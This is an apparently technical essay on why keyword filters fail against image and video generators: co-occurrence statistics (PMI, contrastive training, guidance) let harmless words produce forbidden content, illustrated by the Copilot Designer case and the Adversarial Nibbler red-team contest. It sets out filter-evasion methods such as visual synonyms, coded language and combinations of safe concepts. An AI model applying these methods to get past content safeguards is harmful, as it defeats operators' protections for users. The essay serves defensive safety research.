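# Learned co-occurrence statistics as an attack surface that keyword filters cannot see

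## What image, video and multimodal models do, and what a keyword filter checks

Image generators turn a written prompt into a picture, and video generators turn one into a clip, often with sound. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned examples, from which the models learn statistics about which things go together, such as beaches with swimwear or ambulances with sirens. When two concepts co-occur, meaning that they appear in the same training example (one captioned image, for instance), the model learns to associate them, and a prompt that mentions one makes it more likely to produce the other. Most associations are useful, because without them a user would have to describe every object in a scene. They become a security problem when a harmless word leads the model to produce content that the system's operator forbids. A filter that searches the prompt for forbidden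 words finds none, and the content appears anyway. Sometimes this happens to a user who didn't want such content, and sometimes an attacker chooses the harmless words in order to produce it.

An accidental case became public in March 2024, when Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. His chief concern was that the product could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user", O'Brien reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). Given only the prompt "car accident", it sometimes put a sexually objectified woman into the scene. The term "pro-choice" produced violent pictures, including one of a demon about to eat an infant, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*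 (2024). Jones said he had found more than 200 "concerning images", CNN reported in *A Microsoft employee warns*.

Microsoft reacted within days, and by 8 March Copilot was refusing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The prompt "car accident" still gave the broadcaster CNBC pools of blood and mutilated faces, and "automobile accident" gave women in lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* also describes violent accident pictures, but it relies on CNBC too, so it isn't independent evidence. Microsoft never took the product off the market. Some users who later tried requests like Jones's could no longer get the same results,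 according to *Shane Jones*, a case study from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers.

### From a prompt to a picture or a clip

Copilot Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, but the stages are easier to see in the older DALL·E 2. *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes two components. The first converts a caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of an image, and the second generates a picture from those numbers. The part of a model that turns a prompt into numbers is generally called the text encoder. DALL·E 2 relied on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on pairs of images and texts so that a picture and its caption receive similar numbers. The numbers for "car accident" therefore depend on the pictures that came with such captions.

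The picture itself starts as random noise. In flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind DALL·E 2, training goes roughly like this. Take a real example $x_1$ and some noise $x_0$, blend them as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and adjust the network until it can predict the direction from noise to example, $x_1 - x_0$, when given only the blend, the time $t$ and the encoded caption $c$. To generate something new, the system begins with pure noise and takes many small steps in the predicted direction:

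$$z_{t+\Delta} = z_t + \Delta \cdot v_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

The model uses the encoded prompt $c$ at every step, so the prompt affects both the coarse layout and the fine detail. *Apollo* (2026) and *LTX-2* (2026) each apply this procedure to video and sound together in a single model. In *LTX-2*, both streams begin as noise in a compressed form, and separate decoders turn the results into frames and a waveform.

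Some generators don't use denoising. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into a multimodal language model and contrasts this autoregressive design with DALL·E's diffusion. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and the pieces before it.

With either design, the output is a draw from a probability distribution. *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) writes this as $(\hat{v}, \hat{a}) \sim p_\theta(v, a \mid c)$, where a video $v$ and a soundtrack $a$ are sampled given the text $c$. The prompt narrows the distribution but leaves most of the result undetermined. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds more than three million colour values, and the prompt "car accident" doesn't specify even the time of day, the make of the car, who is standing beside it or what that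 person is wearing. The model has to fill in these details, and what it fills in follows the statistics of its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* similarly says that generative models try to match the distribution of their training data. The same post warned that a model trained on unfiltered images might return explicit ones for "seemingly innocuous prompts".

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that when a prompt didn't specify how people looked, the model tended to draw people who appeared white, female and young. OpenAI responded partly by having ChatGPT rewrite vague requests into detailed ones before they reached the image model. ChatGPT then fills in some of the missing details, and as a language model it has learned associations of its own.

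Sampling also explains why Jones called the unwanted additions random. If, hypothetically, a sexualised person appeared independently in 3 percent of the pictures for some prompt, a user who asked for four pictures would have about an 11 percent chance of getting at least one such image, and an attacker who asked for a hundred would have a 95 percent chance. When Sean Endicott of Windows Central tried an accident prompt, none of his pictures contained the women that CNBC had seen, but this is weak evidence that anything had been fixed.

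### How a multimodal language model takes in pictures and sound

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or audio along with text, and usually answers in text. *OmniScope* (2026) takes Qwen2.5-Omni as a typical design and lists four parts. A vision encoder converts video into tokens (here, vectors of numbers), and an audio encoder does the same for sound. A projector maps both into the space that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the whole sequence. The sequence groups video and audio tokens by time interval, in chronological order.

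*OmniVinci* (2025) describes a system that samples video frames at even intervals and sends each through an image encoder, while one audio encoder handles both natural sound and speech, including spoken requests. A scream or a spoken sentence therefore reaches the language model as vectors, without being transcribed. A keyword filter has no text to check unless the operator adds a transcription step, and the transcript of a scream may well be empty.

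### Where a system can intervene

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the generative model from the system around it, which includes the text filters, prompt rewriters and image checkers that an operator adds. This distinction explains a difference between Copilot and ChatGPT. Both used DALL·E 3, but Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures. The two companies had put different safeguards around the model.

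With $p$ for the prompt and $I$ for the image, Zhang and colleagues describe four places for a safeguard:

- The prompt, $S_T(p)$. This check runs before generation and has only the request to go on. Keyword filters belong here, and so do prompt classifiers, which are trained models that score the meaning of a whole prompt.
- The model itself, $A_\theta$. Developers alter the model so that it refuses certain content or can no longer produce it.
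- The output, $S_I(I)$. A classifier inspects the finished picture and needs no access to the prompt.
- Prompt and output together, $S_M(p, I)$. An evaluator receives both, and can take account of what the user asked for when it judges what came out.

The safeguards OpenAI describes for its image products changed between 2023 and 2026. The DALL·E 3 card of 2023 lists textual blocklists alongside prompt classifiers, refusals by ChatGPT, prompt rewriting and output classifiers. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first checks each request against policy, and a multimodal monitor then examines the text, any input images and the final picture. The 2026 card does not mention blocklists. OpenAI may still run one, since checking a word list takes very little compute, but it evidently no longer considers it worth presenting.

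### What a keyword filter computes

Let $W(p)$ be the set of words and phrases in a prompt $p$, and let $L$ be the operator's list. A keyword filter, also called a blocklist, blocks $p$ exactly when $W(p) \cap L$ is not empty. The model's behaviour doesn't affect the result, so the filter would have blocked the same prompts if Microsoft had replaced DALL·E 3 with a model that could not draw a sexualised figure, or with one that drew one for almost every prompt.

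Keyword filters therefore block harmless prompts and let through prompts that can produce harmful images. 404 Media found in *Et Tu, Bing?* that Microsoft's generator for a time rejected any prompt containing "Julius Caesar" but accepted "Caesar" and produced a Roman leader. The Intercept (2023) reported that Midjourney, another image generator, had banned the word "abortion", which blocks an illustration for a health leaflet as well as a gory image. "Car accident" can produce harmful images, but the phrase itself is harmless, so it isn't on the list. Adding it would block people who want a picture of a dented bumper.

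Copilot is not purely a keyword filter, though. Its refusal for "pro choice" did mention "some words that may be automatically blocked". But it refused when Endicott typed "automobile accident" alone and complied when he put the same phrase in a full question. A filter that looks for the phrase would have blocked both, unless it matched only whole prompts. Copilot also refused a request for children with assault rifles, but with a different message that cited ethical principles. Microsoft was probably running at least one trained check besides the list, and the accident pictures got past that check too.

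### Two early terms from OpenAI

OpenAI had names for both the accident and the attack before Copilot Designer made the news. Its 2022 document on DALL·E 2's risks, quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *The Freudian CLIP*, used "spurious content" for explicit or suggestive material that appears although the prompt is neither explicit nor suggestive and shows no intent to obtain it. The document's example was a request for toys that yields real guns. It also used the term "visual synonyms", which the DALL·E 3 card defines as benign words that can produce content OpenAI would like to moderate, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood". OpenAI concluded in 2023 that visual synonyms expose a weakness of input classifiers and that a system needs several layers of checks.

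The two terms are supposed to differ by intent. The DALL·E 3 card has a separate heading for unsolicited suggestive images, which an early version occasionally produced when prompted for a picnic in a park. The 2022 document described the line between the two terms as "hard to draw and highly contextual". A keyword filter can't draw it at all, because an innocent user and an attacker can type the same sentence.

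The two can also work differently, which the official definitions don't mention. Red liquid looks like blood even if no caption ever mentioned both. Cybernetic Forests makes this point about a picture of an animal lying in ketchup, which the model can assemble from ketchup and animals without any training image of blood. But a wrecked car looks nothing like the woman in the "car accident" pictures, so the model must have learned a link between them, whether from accident scenes or from the many photographs that pose women with cars.

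The term "visual synonym" has lasted better than the other. *AEGIS* (2026) still uses it in its title for a class of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses neither term.

### Attack success rate

Experiments in this field usually report an attack success rate: the share of attempts that a judge rates as having produced the forbidden content. With $n$ attempts and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise,

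$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(I_i)$$

Jones's 200 images don't give a rate because the number of attempts is missing. Where a rate is available, it is only as reliable as $J$, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. For sexual content, the criterion was exposed genitalia, so other provocative pictures were acceptable. Under that rule, the lacy clothing on the wrecked cars would not count as sexual content, though Jones thought it serious enough to write to a regulator. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which two harmless concepts combine into a harmful picture. They counted an attack as successful only if the image showed both concepts and carried the unsafe meaning. A model that often fails to draw both concepts therefore scores as hard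 to attack, so they also report how often each model draws both.

To train an output classifier for DALL·E 3, OpenAI first labelled images by whether a text moderation tool had flagged their prompts. The labels proved unreliable because flagged prompts produced safe images fairly often. This method would be even less suitable for detecting attacks through learned associations, because a successful attack produces an unsafe image from an unflagged prompt, and every such image would be labelled safe.

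An attack success rate depends as much on where it is measured as on the judge. In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reports generating 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader, deciding by consensus of ten judgements, found violations in 685 of them (22.0 percent). After the prompt and image checks, 27 violating images remained (0.9 percent of the original set). Either figure could be called the attack success rate, the first for the model and the second for the system. Five months later, the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 used the older product as a baseline and reported that 1.64 percent of its images were unsafe and reached the user. The test prompts, grading and safeguards may all have changed, so the two percentages don't show that the older product had become less safe.

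## How co-occurrence in training data becomes an association, and how weak cues add up

Anyone with the training captions can calculate how strongly a harmless phrase such as "car accident" is linked to other content. Some algebra shows how that link passes from the captions into the text encoder and then into the picture.

### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count of shared captions is a poor measure of association, because two very common concepts share many captions even if they have nothing to do with each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce. If $p(A)$ is the share of captions that mention $A$ (from here on, $p$ is a probability and no longer a prompt), then

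$$\mathrm{PMI}(A,B) = \ln \frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 captions. Concept $A$ occurs in 10,000 of them, concept $B$ in 5,000, and both together in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, $B$ would occur in 0.5 percent of the captions with $A$, the same rate as in the whole collection, which is 50 captions. The actual count is 20 times that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. PMI is zero for unrelated concepts and negative for concepts that occur together less often than chance would predict.

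The formula can also be turned round to give a probability:

$$p(B \mid A) = p(B)\, e^{\mathrm{PMI}(A,B)} = 0.5\% \times 20 = 10\%$$

A generator that matched its training data perfectly would therefore put $B$ in one in ten of its pictures for the prompt $A$, even though the prompt doesn't mention $B$.

A high PMI doesn't always mean a high probability. If $B$ occurred in only 50 captions and the ratio was still 20, $B$ would appear in 0.1 percent of the pictures for $A$. Content that is already common can become a nuisance even when the association is weak.

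PMI is also unreliable for rare words. Two words that each occur once, in the same caption, get a PMI of 13.8 in this collection on the strength of a single example. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, had to deal with this when they calculated PMI for LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They kept only words that occur more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718, and adjusted the counts so that pairs that never meet still get a finite value. (Their printed formulas divide by the number of concepts instead of the number of captions. This shifts every PMI by the same amount, so the ranking of pairs stays the same.)

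### Why contrastive training produces PMI

CLIP, the network that supplied DALL·E 2's text encoder, is trained to match pictures to captions. The best way to do this is to learn PMI, even though CLIP is never given PMI values.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions. For an image $x$ and a caption $y$, the model calculates a score

$$s(x,y) = b + \frac{f(x) \cdot g(y)}{\tau}$$

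where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, the dot product measures how closely their two vectors align, and $\tau$ and $b$ are constants. The model then has to pick the true caption of $x$ out of the $N$ in the batch. It gives caption $j$ the probability $e^{s(x,y_j)} / \sum_k e^{s(x,y_k)}$, and training adjusts the encoders to raise this probability for the true caption.

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove what the best possible score is. The proof has four steps.

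1. Suppose caption $j$ is the true one. Then it comes from the captions that go with $x$, with probability $p(y_j \mid x)$, while the others come from the collection at large. The probability of seeing this particular list of captions is $p(y_j \mid x)\prod_{i \neq j} p(y_i)$.
2. Every position in the list is equally likely to hold the true caption. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is in position $j$ equals the product above divided by the sum of all $N$ such products. Dividing top and bottom by $\prod_i p(y_i)$ leaves
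$$\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_k r(x,y_k)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$
3. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. This requires $s(x,y) = \ln r(x,y) + a(x)$. The extra term $a(x)$ can be anything, because adding the same number to every score for one image doesn't change the probabilities.
4. CLIP also trains in the other direction and picks the right image for each caption. By the same argument, $s(x,y) = \ln r(x,y) + d(y)$. So $a(x) = d(y)$ for practically every image and caption, which is only possible if both are the same constant $C$.

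The best score is therefore $\ln r(x,y) + C$, and $\ln r(x,y)$ is the PMI between the image and the caption. If one candidate caption has a ratio of 20 and the only other has a ratio of 1, a perfectly trained model gives the first a probability of 20/21, or 95 percent. The result also holds for the loss of SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) had already summarized this kind of learning as the rule "find an embedding in which similarity equals PMI".

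This is the PMI between a whole image and a whole caption, while the worked example was about two concepts. The two are closely related. Take all the images that show $B$ and average $r(x,c)$ over them, for some prompt $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid B}\big[r(x,c)\big] = \sum_{x \text{ shows } B} \frac{p(x)}{p(B)} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(B \mid c)}{p(B)}$$

For the prompt $A$, this average is 20, so a perfectly trained CLIP scores at least some pictures of $B$ as a very good match for a caption that names only $A$.

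Real CLIP models fall short of this in several ways. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution, that every combination of image and caption has a nonzero probability, and that the score can take any form. But CLIP's scores are bounded, and if the encoders produce vectors with $d$ numbers, any table of scores between images and captions has a rank of at most $d+1$. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's list alone form about 236 million pairs, so the model has to compress heavily and learns only an approximation of PMI. It presumably preserves strong and frequent associations best. Huh and colleagues go further than Gupta and colleagues in arguing that images and text lead to the same PMI, but they acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only if a caption preserves all the information in the scene, which captions don't.

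In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on how this changes the text encoder. They tested whether the vector for a category such as "dog" lies closer to its members than to unrelated things. For text, an untrained CLIP did badly and a trained one did well. They explain that the caption "dog" goes with pictures of both labradors and corgis, so training pulls the text vector towards the average of those pictures. They studied only categories, and their proof keeps the image vectors fixed, but the same averaging should pull the vector for "accident" towards whatever else the accident pictures contain.

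Gupta and colleagues also prove that two models trained on different collections can end up with the same scores, apart from a constant. This holds if both collections come from the same underlying data and the chance of keeping an image doesn't depend on its caption, or the reverse. An association that an attacker finds in one such model is then worth trying on another. A filter for image resolution might roughly meet the second condition, but a filter for violent images doesn't, because it removes a larger share of the pictures captioned "battle" than of those captioned "beach".

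### Guidance pushes the picture towards a higher PMI

CLIP only scores pictures, so a separate model has to generate them. A diffusion model that matched its training data would already show $B$ in 10 percent of its pictures for $A$. But text-to-image systems usually exaggerate the prompt's influence to make the pictures follow it more closely.

The standard method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the caption is sometimes missing, so that one network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the system runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two noise predictions:

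$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the prompt and $w$ the strength of guidance. If $w$ is zero, the system uses only the prediction made with the prompt.

To see what the formula does, note that the predicted noise points away from more probable pictures: $\epsilon(z,c) \approx -\sigma \nabla_z \ln p(z \mid c)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\nabla_z$ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The same holds without the prompt. Substituting both and dividing by $-\sigma$ gives the direction in which the guided system moves:

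$$\nabla_z \ln p(z \mid c) + w\big[\nabla_z \ln p(z \mid c) - \nabla_z \ln p(z)\big] = \nabla_z \ln p(z \mid c) + w\,\nabla_z \ln \frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z)}$$

The last logarithm is the PMI between picture and prompt. So each step moves towards pictures that are probable given the prompt and, with strength $w$, towards pictures with higher PMI. By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$ equals $p(c \mid z)/p(c)$, so guidance favours pictures that are likely to have the prompt as their caption.

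The same PMI of 3.0 can lead to two very different results, so guidance does not always amplify associations. At a fixed noise level, the guided direction corresponds to a distribution proportional to $p(z \mid c)\, r(z,c)^w$. We can apply this to finished pictures, using the counts from the worked example and $w = 1$.

- Suppose $A$ is a plainly visible object, and a caption mentions $A$ exactly when the picture shows it. Then $r = 1/p(A) = 100$ for every picture of $A$, with or without $B$. Guidance multiplies all of them by the same factor, and $B$ stays at 10 percent.
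- Suppose instead that $A$ has no look of its own, and $B$ is the only visible sign that the caption fits. Then $r$ is 20 for pictures with $B$ and about 0.90 for the rest. The weights become $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and $0.9 \times 0.90 = 0.81$, so $B$ appears in 71 percent of the pictures. With $w = 2$ it appears in 98 percent.

Most prompts probably lie somewhere in between. If this reasoning is right, guidance should exaggerate associations most for abstract words, because other things in the picture have to show that the word fits. Copilot Designer drew violent scenes for one such word, "pro-choice", though it's only a conjecture that guidance contributed. Concrete prompts may also be affected, because the picture is mostly noise in the first steps. If a crash isn't recognisable yet, anything typical of crash pictures counts as evidence for the prompt.

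The 71 percent figure is not a prediction for any real system, because the calculation assumes that the network's two noise predictions are exactly right. Ho and Salimans point out that an ordinary neural network's predictions need not be the gradient of any function. In that case, the process only resembles climbing a PMI surface.

A second problem is that the system moves through many noise levels, and following the right direction at each of them doesn't produce the distribution $p(z \mid c)\, r(z,c)^w$ at the end. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact result for samplers that add no fresh noise along the way. With $\omega = 1 + w$, the simple distribution needs an extra factor

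$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega(\omega-1)\int g^2(t)\,\big\|\nabla \ln p_t(z_t \mid c) - \nabla \ln p_t(z_t)\big\|^2\, dt\Big)$$

where $g(t)$ describes how quickly noise enters at time $t$, and the integral runs along the path that leads to the finished picture. The factor reduces the share of pictures whose path passes through regions where the prompt makes a large difference to the direction. Samples from a toy model, for which Jiang and Ma could calculate everything exactly, closely matched the formula.

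The effect of guidance is also limited. In *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, Premkumar (2025) examined how guidance changes mutual information, which is the average PMI over all pictures and prompts. Premkumar shows that mutual information does not grow by a factor of $(1+w)^2$, even though its formula contains the square of the difference that guidance multiplies, because the guided process no longer corresponds to any process of adding noise. In an experiment with simple Gaussian data, mutual information rose with $w$ and then levelled off.

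Premkumar also finds that guidance acts mainly early in generation. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a second network recorded what the diffusion model used at different noise levels. The record from the final, least noisy tenth of the process contained little to no information about which digit the picture showed. The diffusion model was small, and it worked from these records instead of written prompts. If large text-to-image models behave the same way, an associated object enters the picture in the early steps, along with the overall layout, and the later steps only add its texture.

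Stronger guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, but it also makes them less natural and less varied, which gives operators a reason to keep the guidance strength $w$ moderate. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) define alignment as the average PMI between picture and prompt, and compare it with the distance from what the model would draw without guidance. They prove that, even for an ideal sampler, each further unit of alignment adds $w$ units of distance, so the same gain in alignment adds more distance as guidance gets stronger. Real samplers do worse. An operator could also lower $w$ to weaken unwanted associations, but the pictures would then follow the prompt less well.

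### What experiments on CLIP found

The derivations suggest that CLIP should score a picture partly by which things usually appear together. Qu and Xie tested whether this affects its accuracy. They chose 200,000 word pairs from LAION-400M, each combining a class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with another object or property. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both words, the image generator Flux.1-dev drew the picture, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to identify the ImageNet class.

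CLIP was more accurate when the two words had a high PMI in its training captions. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher in the top 5 percent of pairs than in the bottom 5 percent, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. That correlation describes averages over groups of pictures, because CLIP's answer for a single picture is either right or wrong. It doesn't show that PMI nearly decides the outcome for each picture, and the 14-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect.

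Flux has learned associations too, which weakens this test. If it draws unusual pairs less clearly, CLIP will make more mistakes on them for reasons unrelated to CLIP. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test with real photographs from ImageNet, pasting a small picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random place in each. The main object was still there, but accuracy again depended on how often the two concepts appear in the same caption, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points. This is more convincing evidence than the first test, although Flux also drew the pasted objects. Both tests use words in captions as a stand-in for what the pictures show, and many captions leave out most of the scene.

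Further training on edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new photographs of the same kind but hardly changed it on the drawn pictures, so CLIP hadn't learned a general ability to separate objects from the things they usually appear with. Larger models didn't help much either, with the gap on the drawn pictures falling from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 in the largest. Qu and Xie found similar correlations in LLaVA, a multimodal language model that uses CLIP to process images.

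An earlier experiment shows a more extreme form of this effect. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and asked for the colour of one of them, with five colours to choose from. CLIP was right 93 percent of the time when the picture contained a single object. With two objects, it was right 1.1 percent of the time, far below chance, and 93.2 percent of the time it chose the other object's colour, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

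Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats both the picture and the text as a bag of concepts, without recording which property belongs to which object. The word "lemon" accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour. That leaves the eggplant, which "purple" matches best of the five colour options. They checked this explanation with fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, so that a colour was no longer associated with a particular object. The bias disappeared, and CLIP chose between the two colours in the picture almost at random.

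The bias was about equally strong in CLIP models of very different sizes. It also affected parts and wholes, such as cars and wheels. On a scale from 0 to 1, CLIP, which uses contrastive training, scored 0.961, while OFA, which learns only by predicting the next piece of its output, scored 0.111. Models that combined both kinds of training mostly fell in between. This suggests that contrastive training causes the bias, but the models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training method.

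The word "purple" can stand in for an eggplant that the text doesn't name, and a keyword filter looking for "eggplant" would miss it. Other harmless words might stand in for something on the blocklist in the same way. But both studies measured recognition of ordinary objects, not how often a generator adds an unrequested object to a picture, let alone a harmful one. A generator also learns from its own set of captioned pictures, so its associations may be stronger or weaker than those of its text encoder.

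### How weak cues add up

So far the prompt has contained one cue, a harmless element that makes some other content more probable. Real prompts contain several, and their effects can multiply.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let $h$ stand for the harmful content and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the cues. If the cues are independent of each other, both among harmful pictures and among harmless ones, then

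$$\frac{p(h \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{p(\text{not } h \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \frac{p(h)}{p(\text{not } h)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(c_i \mid h)}{p(c_i \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Each cue multiplies the odds of the content by its own factor, which is close to $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$ when the content is rare. In the worked example, $A$ multiplies the odds of $B$ by 22 and the probability of $B$ by 20.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of all pictures are harmful in a particular way, and that three cues each multiply the odds by 10. A factor of 10 corresponds to a PMI of about 2.3, so each cue is weaker than the association in the worked example.

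| Cues in the prompt | Odds of harm | Probability per picture | Probability of at least one in four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| One | 10 to 999 | 1% | 4% |
| Two | 100 to 999 | 9% | 32% |
| Three | 1,000 to 999 | 50% | 94% |

A rule that scores each cue separately gets 1 percent three times and never the 50 percent for the combination. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. All three cues still pass if the operator blocks only what scores above 5 percent. Blocking everything from 1 percent up would forbid each cue by itself, even though 99 out of 100 pictures from prompts with just one of them would have been fine. The rule has to assess the cues together, which a keyword filter can't do unless somebody has put the combination on its list.

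The table's result depends heavily on the assumption that the cues are independent. An ambulance and a siren usually come together, so once the prompt mentions the ambulance, the siren adds little. If three cues always occurred together, the second and third would add nothing and the probability would stay at 1 percent. Some words also have factors below 1. "Toy", for example, presumably makes real injuries less likely. The table therefore illustrates how quickly independent evidence accumulates, but the probability for a real prompt will often be lower.

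Qu and Xie's data weakly suggest that more than one pair of concepts matters at once. When they replaced the PMI of the two chosen words with the average PMI of all the pairs in the caption, the accuracy gap grew from 14 to 18 points and the correlation rose from 0.97 to 0.99, so the other words carried some information too. However, averaging PMI is not the same as multiplying odds, and this result again concerns recognition.

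### When only the combination carries evidence

In the odds calculation, each cue was weakly associated with the harmful content, so an analyst could find all three by measuring their PMI with that content. This doesn't work if a cue is associated with the harm only when it appears with another cue.

Suppose that out of 1,000,000 captioned pictures, 10,000 have cue $X$, 10,000 have cue $Y$, and 10,000 are harmful. $X$ and $Y$ occur together in 100 pictures, which is what chance predicts, and all 100 are harmful. The other 9,900 harmful pictures contain neither cue, so no picture with only one cue is harmful.

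Of the 10,000 pictures with $X$, 100 are harmful. That is 1 percent, the same rate as in the whole collection, so the PMI between $X$ and the harm is zero. The same is true of $Y$. The PMI between $X$ and $Y$ is also zero, so the two cues appear together only as often as chance predicts. Yet a prompt with both cues leads to harm every time. Multiplying the odds fails to predict this because each factor is 1, which leaves the predicted probability at 1 percent.

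PMI can be extended to cover such cases. Qu and Xie mention a version for any number of concepts, which compares how often all of them occur together with the product of their separate frequencies:

$$\ln \frac{p(c_1,\dots,c_n)}{\prod_i p(c_i)}$$

The ratio for $X$, $Y$ and the harm together is 100, and its logarithm is about 4.6, although the logarithm for each of the three pairs is zero. Qu and Xie's experiments use only pairs.

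*DiffusionPID* (2024), a method for interpreting diffusion models, splits the information that two terms in a prompt give about a picture into four parts: what both terms provide, what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and what they provide only in combination, which is called synergy. The ambulance and the siren mostly provide the same information, whereas $X$ and $Y$ provide information about the harm only through synergy.

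The example is simplified, since real cues rarely have a PMI of exactly zero. Two cues can still cause trouble if each is no more suspicious than thousands of ordinary words, but the pair is much more suspicious than the two factors would predict.

Searching the training data for such combinations quickly becomes impractical. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's list form about 1.7 trillion groups of three, and most of these groups would have too few examples to judge. Even two unrelated words that each occur in 10,000 of 400 million captions would appear together in only 0.25 captions on average. A count of zero doesn't show whether such a pair is harmless, and the model will still generate an image when a user types both words.

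## Harmless words that produce harmful images

The experiments on CLIP measured recognition. Experiments on generators are harder to interpret, because a harmless word can lead to a harmful picture for at least three reasons:

- Likeness. The prompt names something that looks like the forbidden content. Ketchup on a shirt can pass for a wound, even if the model draws exactly what the user asked for.
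- Association. The model adds something that the prompt doesn't mention, because the two usually go together in the training data. The sexualised women in Copilot Designer's "car accident" pictures are probably a case of this.
- Paraphrase. The prompt describes the forbidden content indirectly, for example with a euphemism. The user asks for the content and gets it, but avoids the listed words.

All three get past a keyword filter, but a better check would be more effective against some than others. A reader who understands a paraphrase knows what the picture will show. With likeness, the reader also has to imagine how the scene will look. With association, the reader has to know what this particular model tends to add, because the harmful part isn't in the prompt.

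Association can be tested by changing the cue and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. If $c$ is the prompt with the cue, $c'$ is the same prompt without it, and $h$ is the harmful content, then association predicts

$$\frac{p(h \mid c)}{p(h \mid c')} > 1$$

A high rate for $c$ alone is weaker evidence, because the model might add the same content to almost any picture. Most studies of harmless prompts report only the rate for $c$.

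### What people found by hand

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find prompts that look safe but produce unsafe pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from five models (DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), and submitted any picture they considered harmful. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted something. The round produced more than 10,000 prompt-picture pairs with automatic safety labels. Participants submitted about 1,500 pairs, and five professional raters judged each one.

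Participants, who could choose more than one label, marked 55 percent of their submissions as sexually explicit, 27 percent as stereotypes or bias, 21 percent as violent or graphic and 2 percent as hateful. The raters mostly agreed with them about sex and violence but not about bias. At least three of the five raters saw sexual content in 769 pictures, compared with 821 marked by participants, but they saw stereotypes in only 3, compared with 407.

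Participants and raters also recorded how each prompt worked:

| Method | According to participants | According to at least three raters |
|---|---|---|
| No concrete attack | 754 | 342 |
| Sensitive terms | 360 | 265 |
| Visual similarity | 210 | 87 |
| Unsafe combination of safe concepts | 164 | 1 |
| Coded language or symbols | 147 | 336 |
| Other | 88 | 355 |

The form had options for visual similarity, which is likeness, and coded language, which is a kind of paraphrase, but none for association. Participants probably put some cases of association under "no concrete attack", which they chose for half of their submissions, but that answer only means that they had no particular trick in mind. The raters saw coded language more than twice as often as the participants did, so some prompts were less innocent than they seemed to the people who wrote them.

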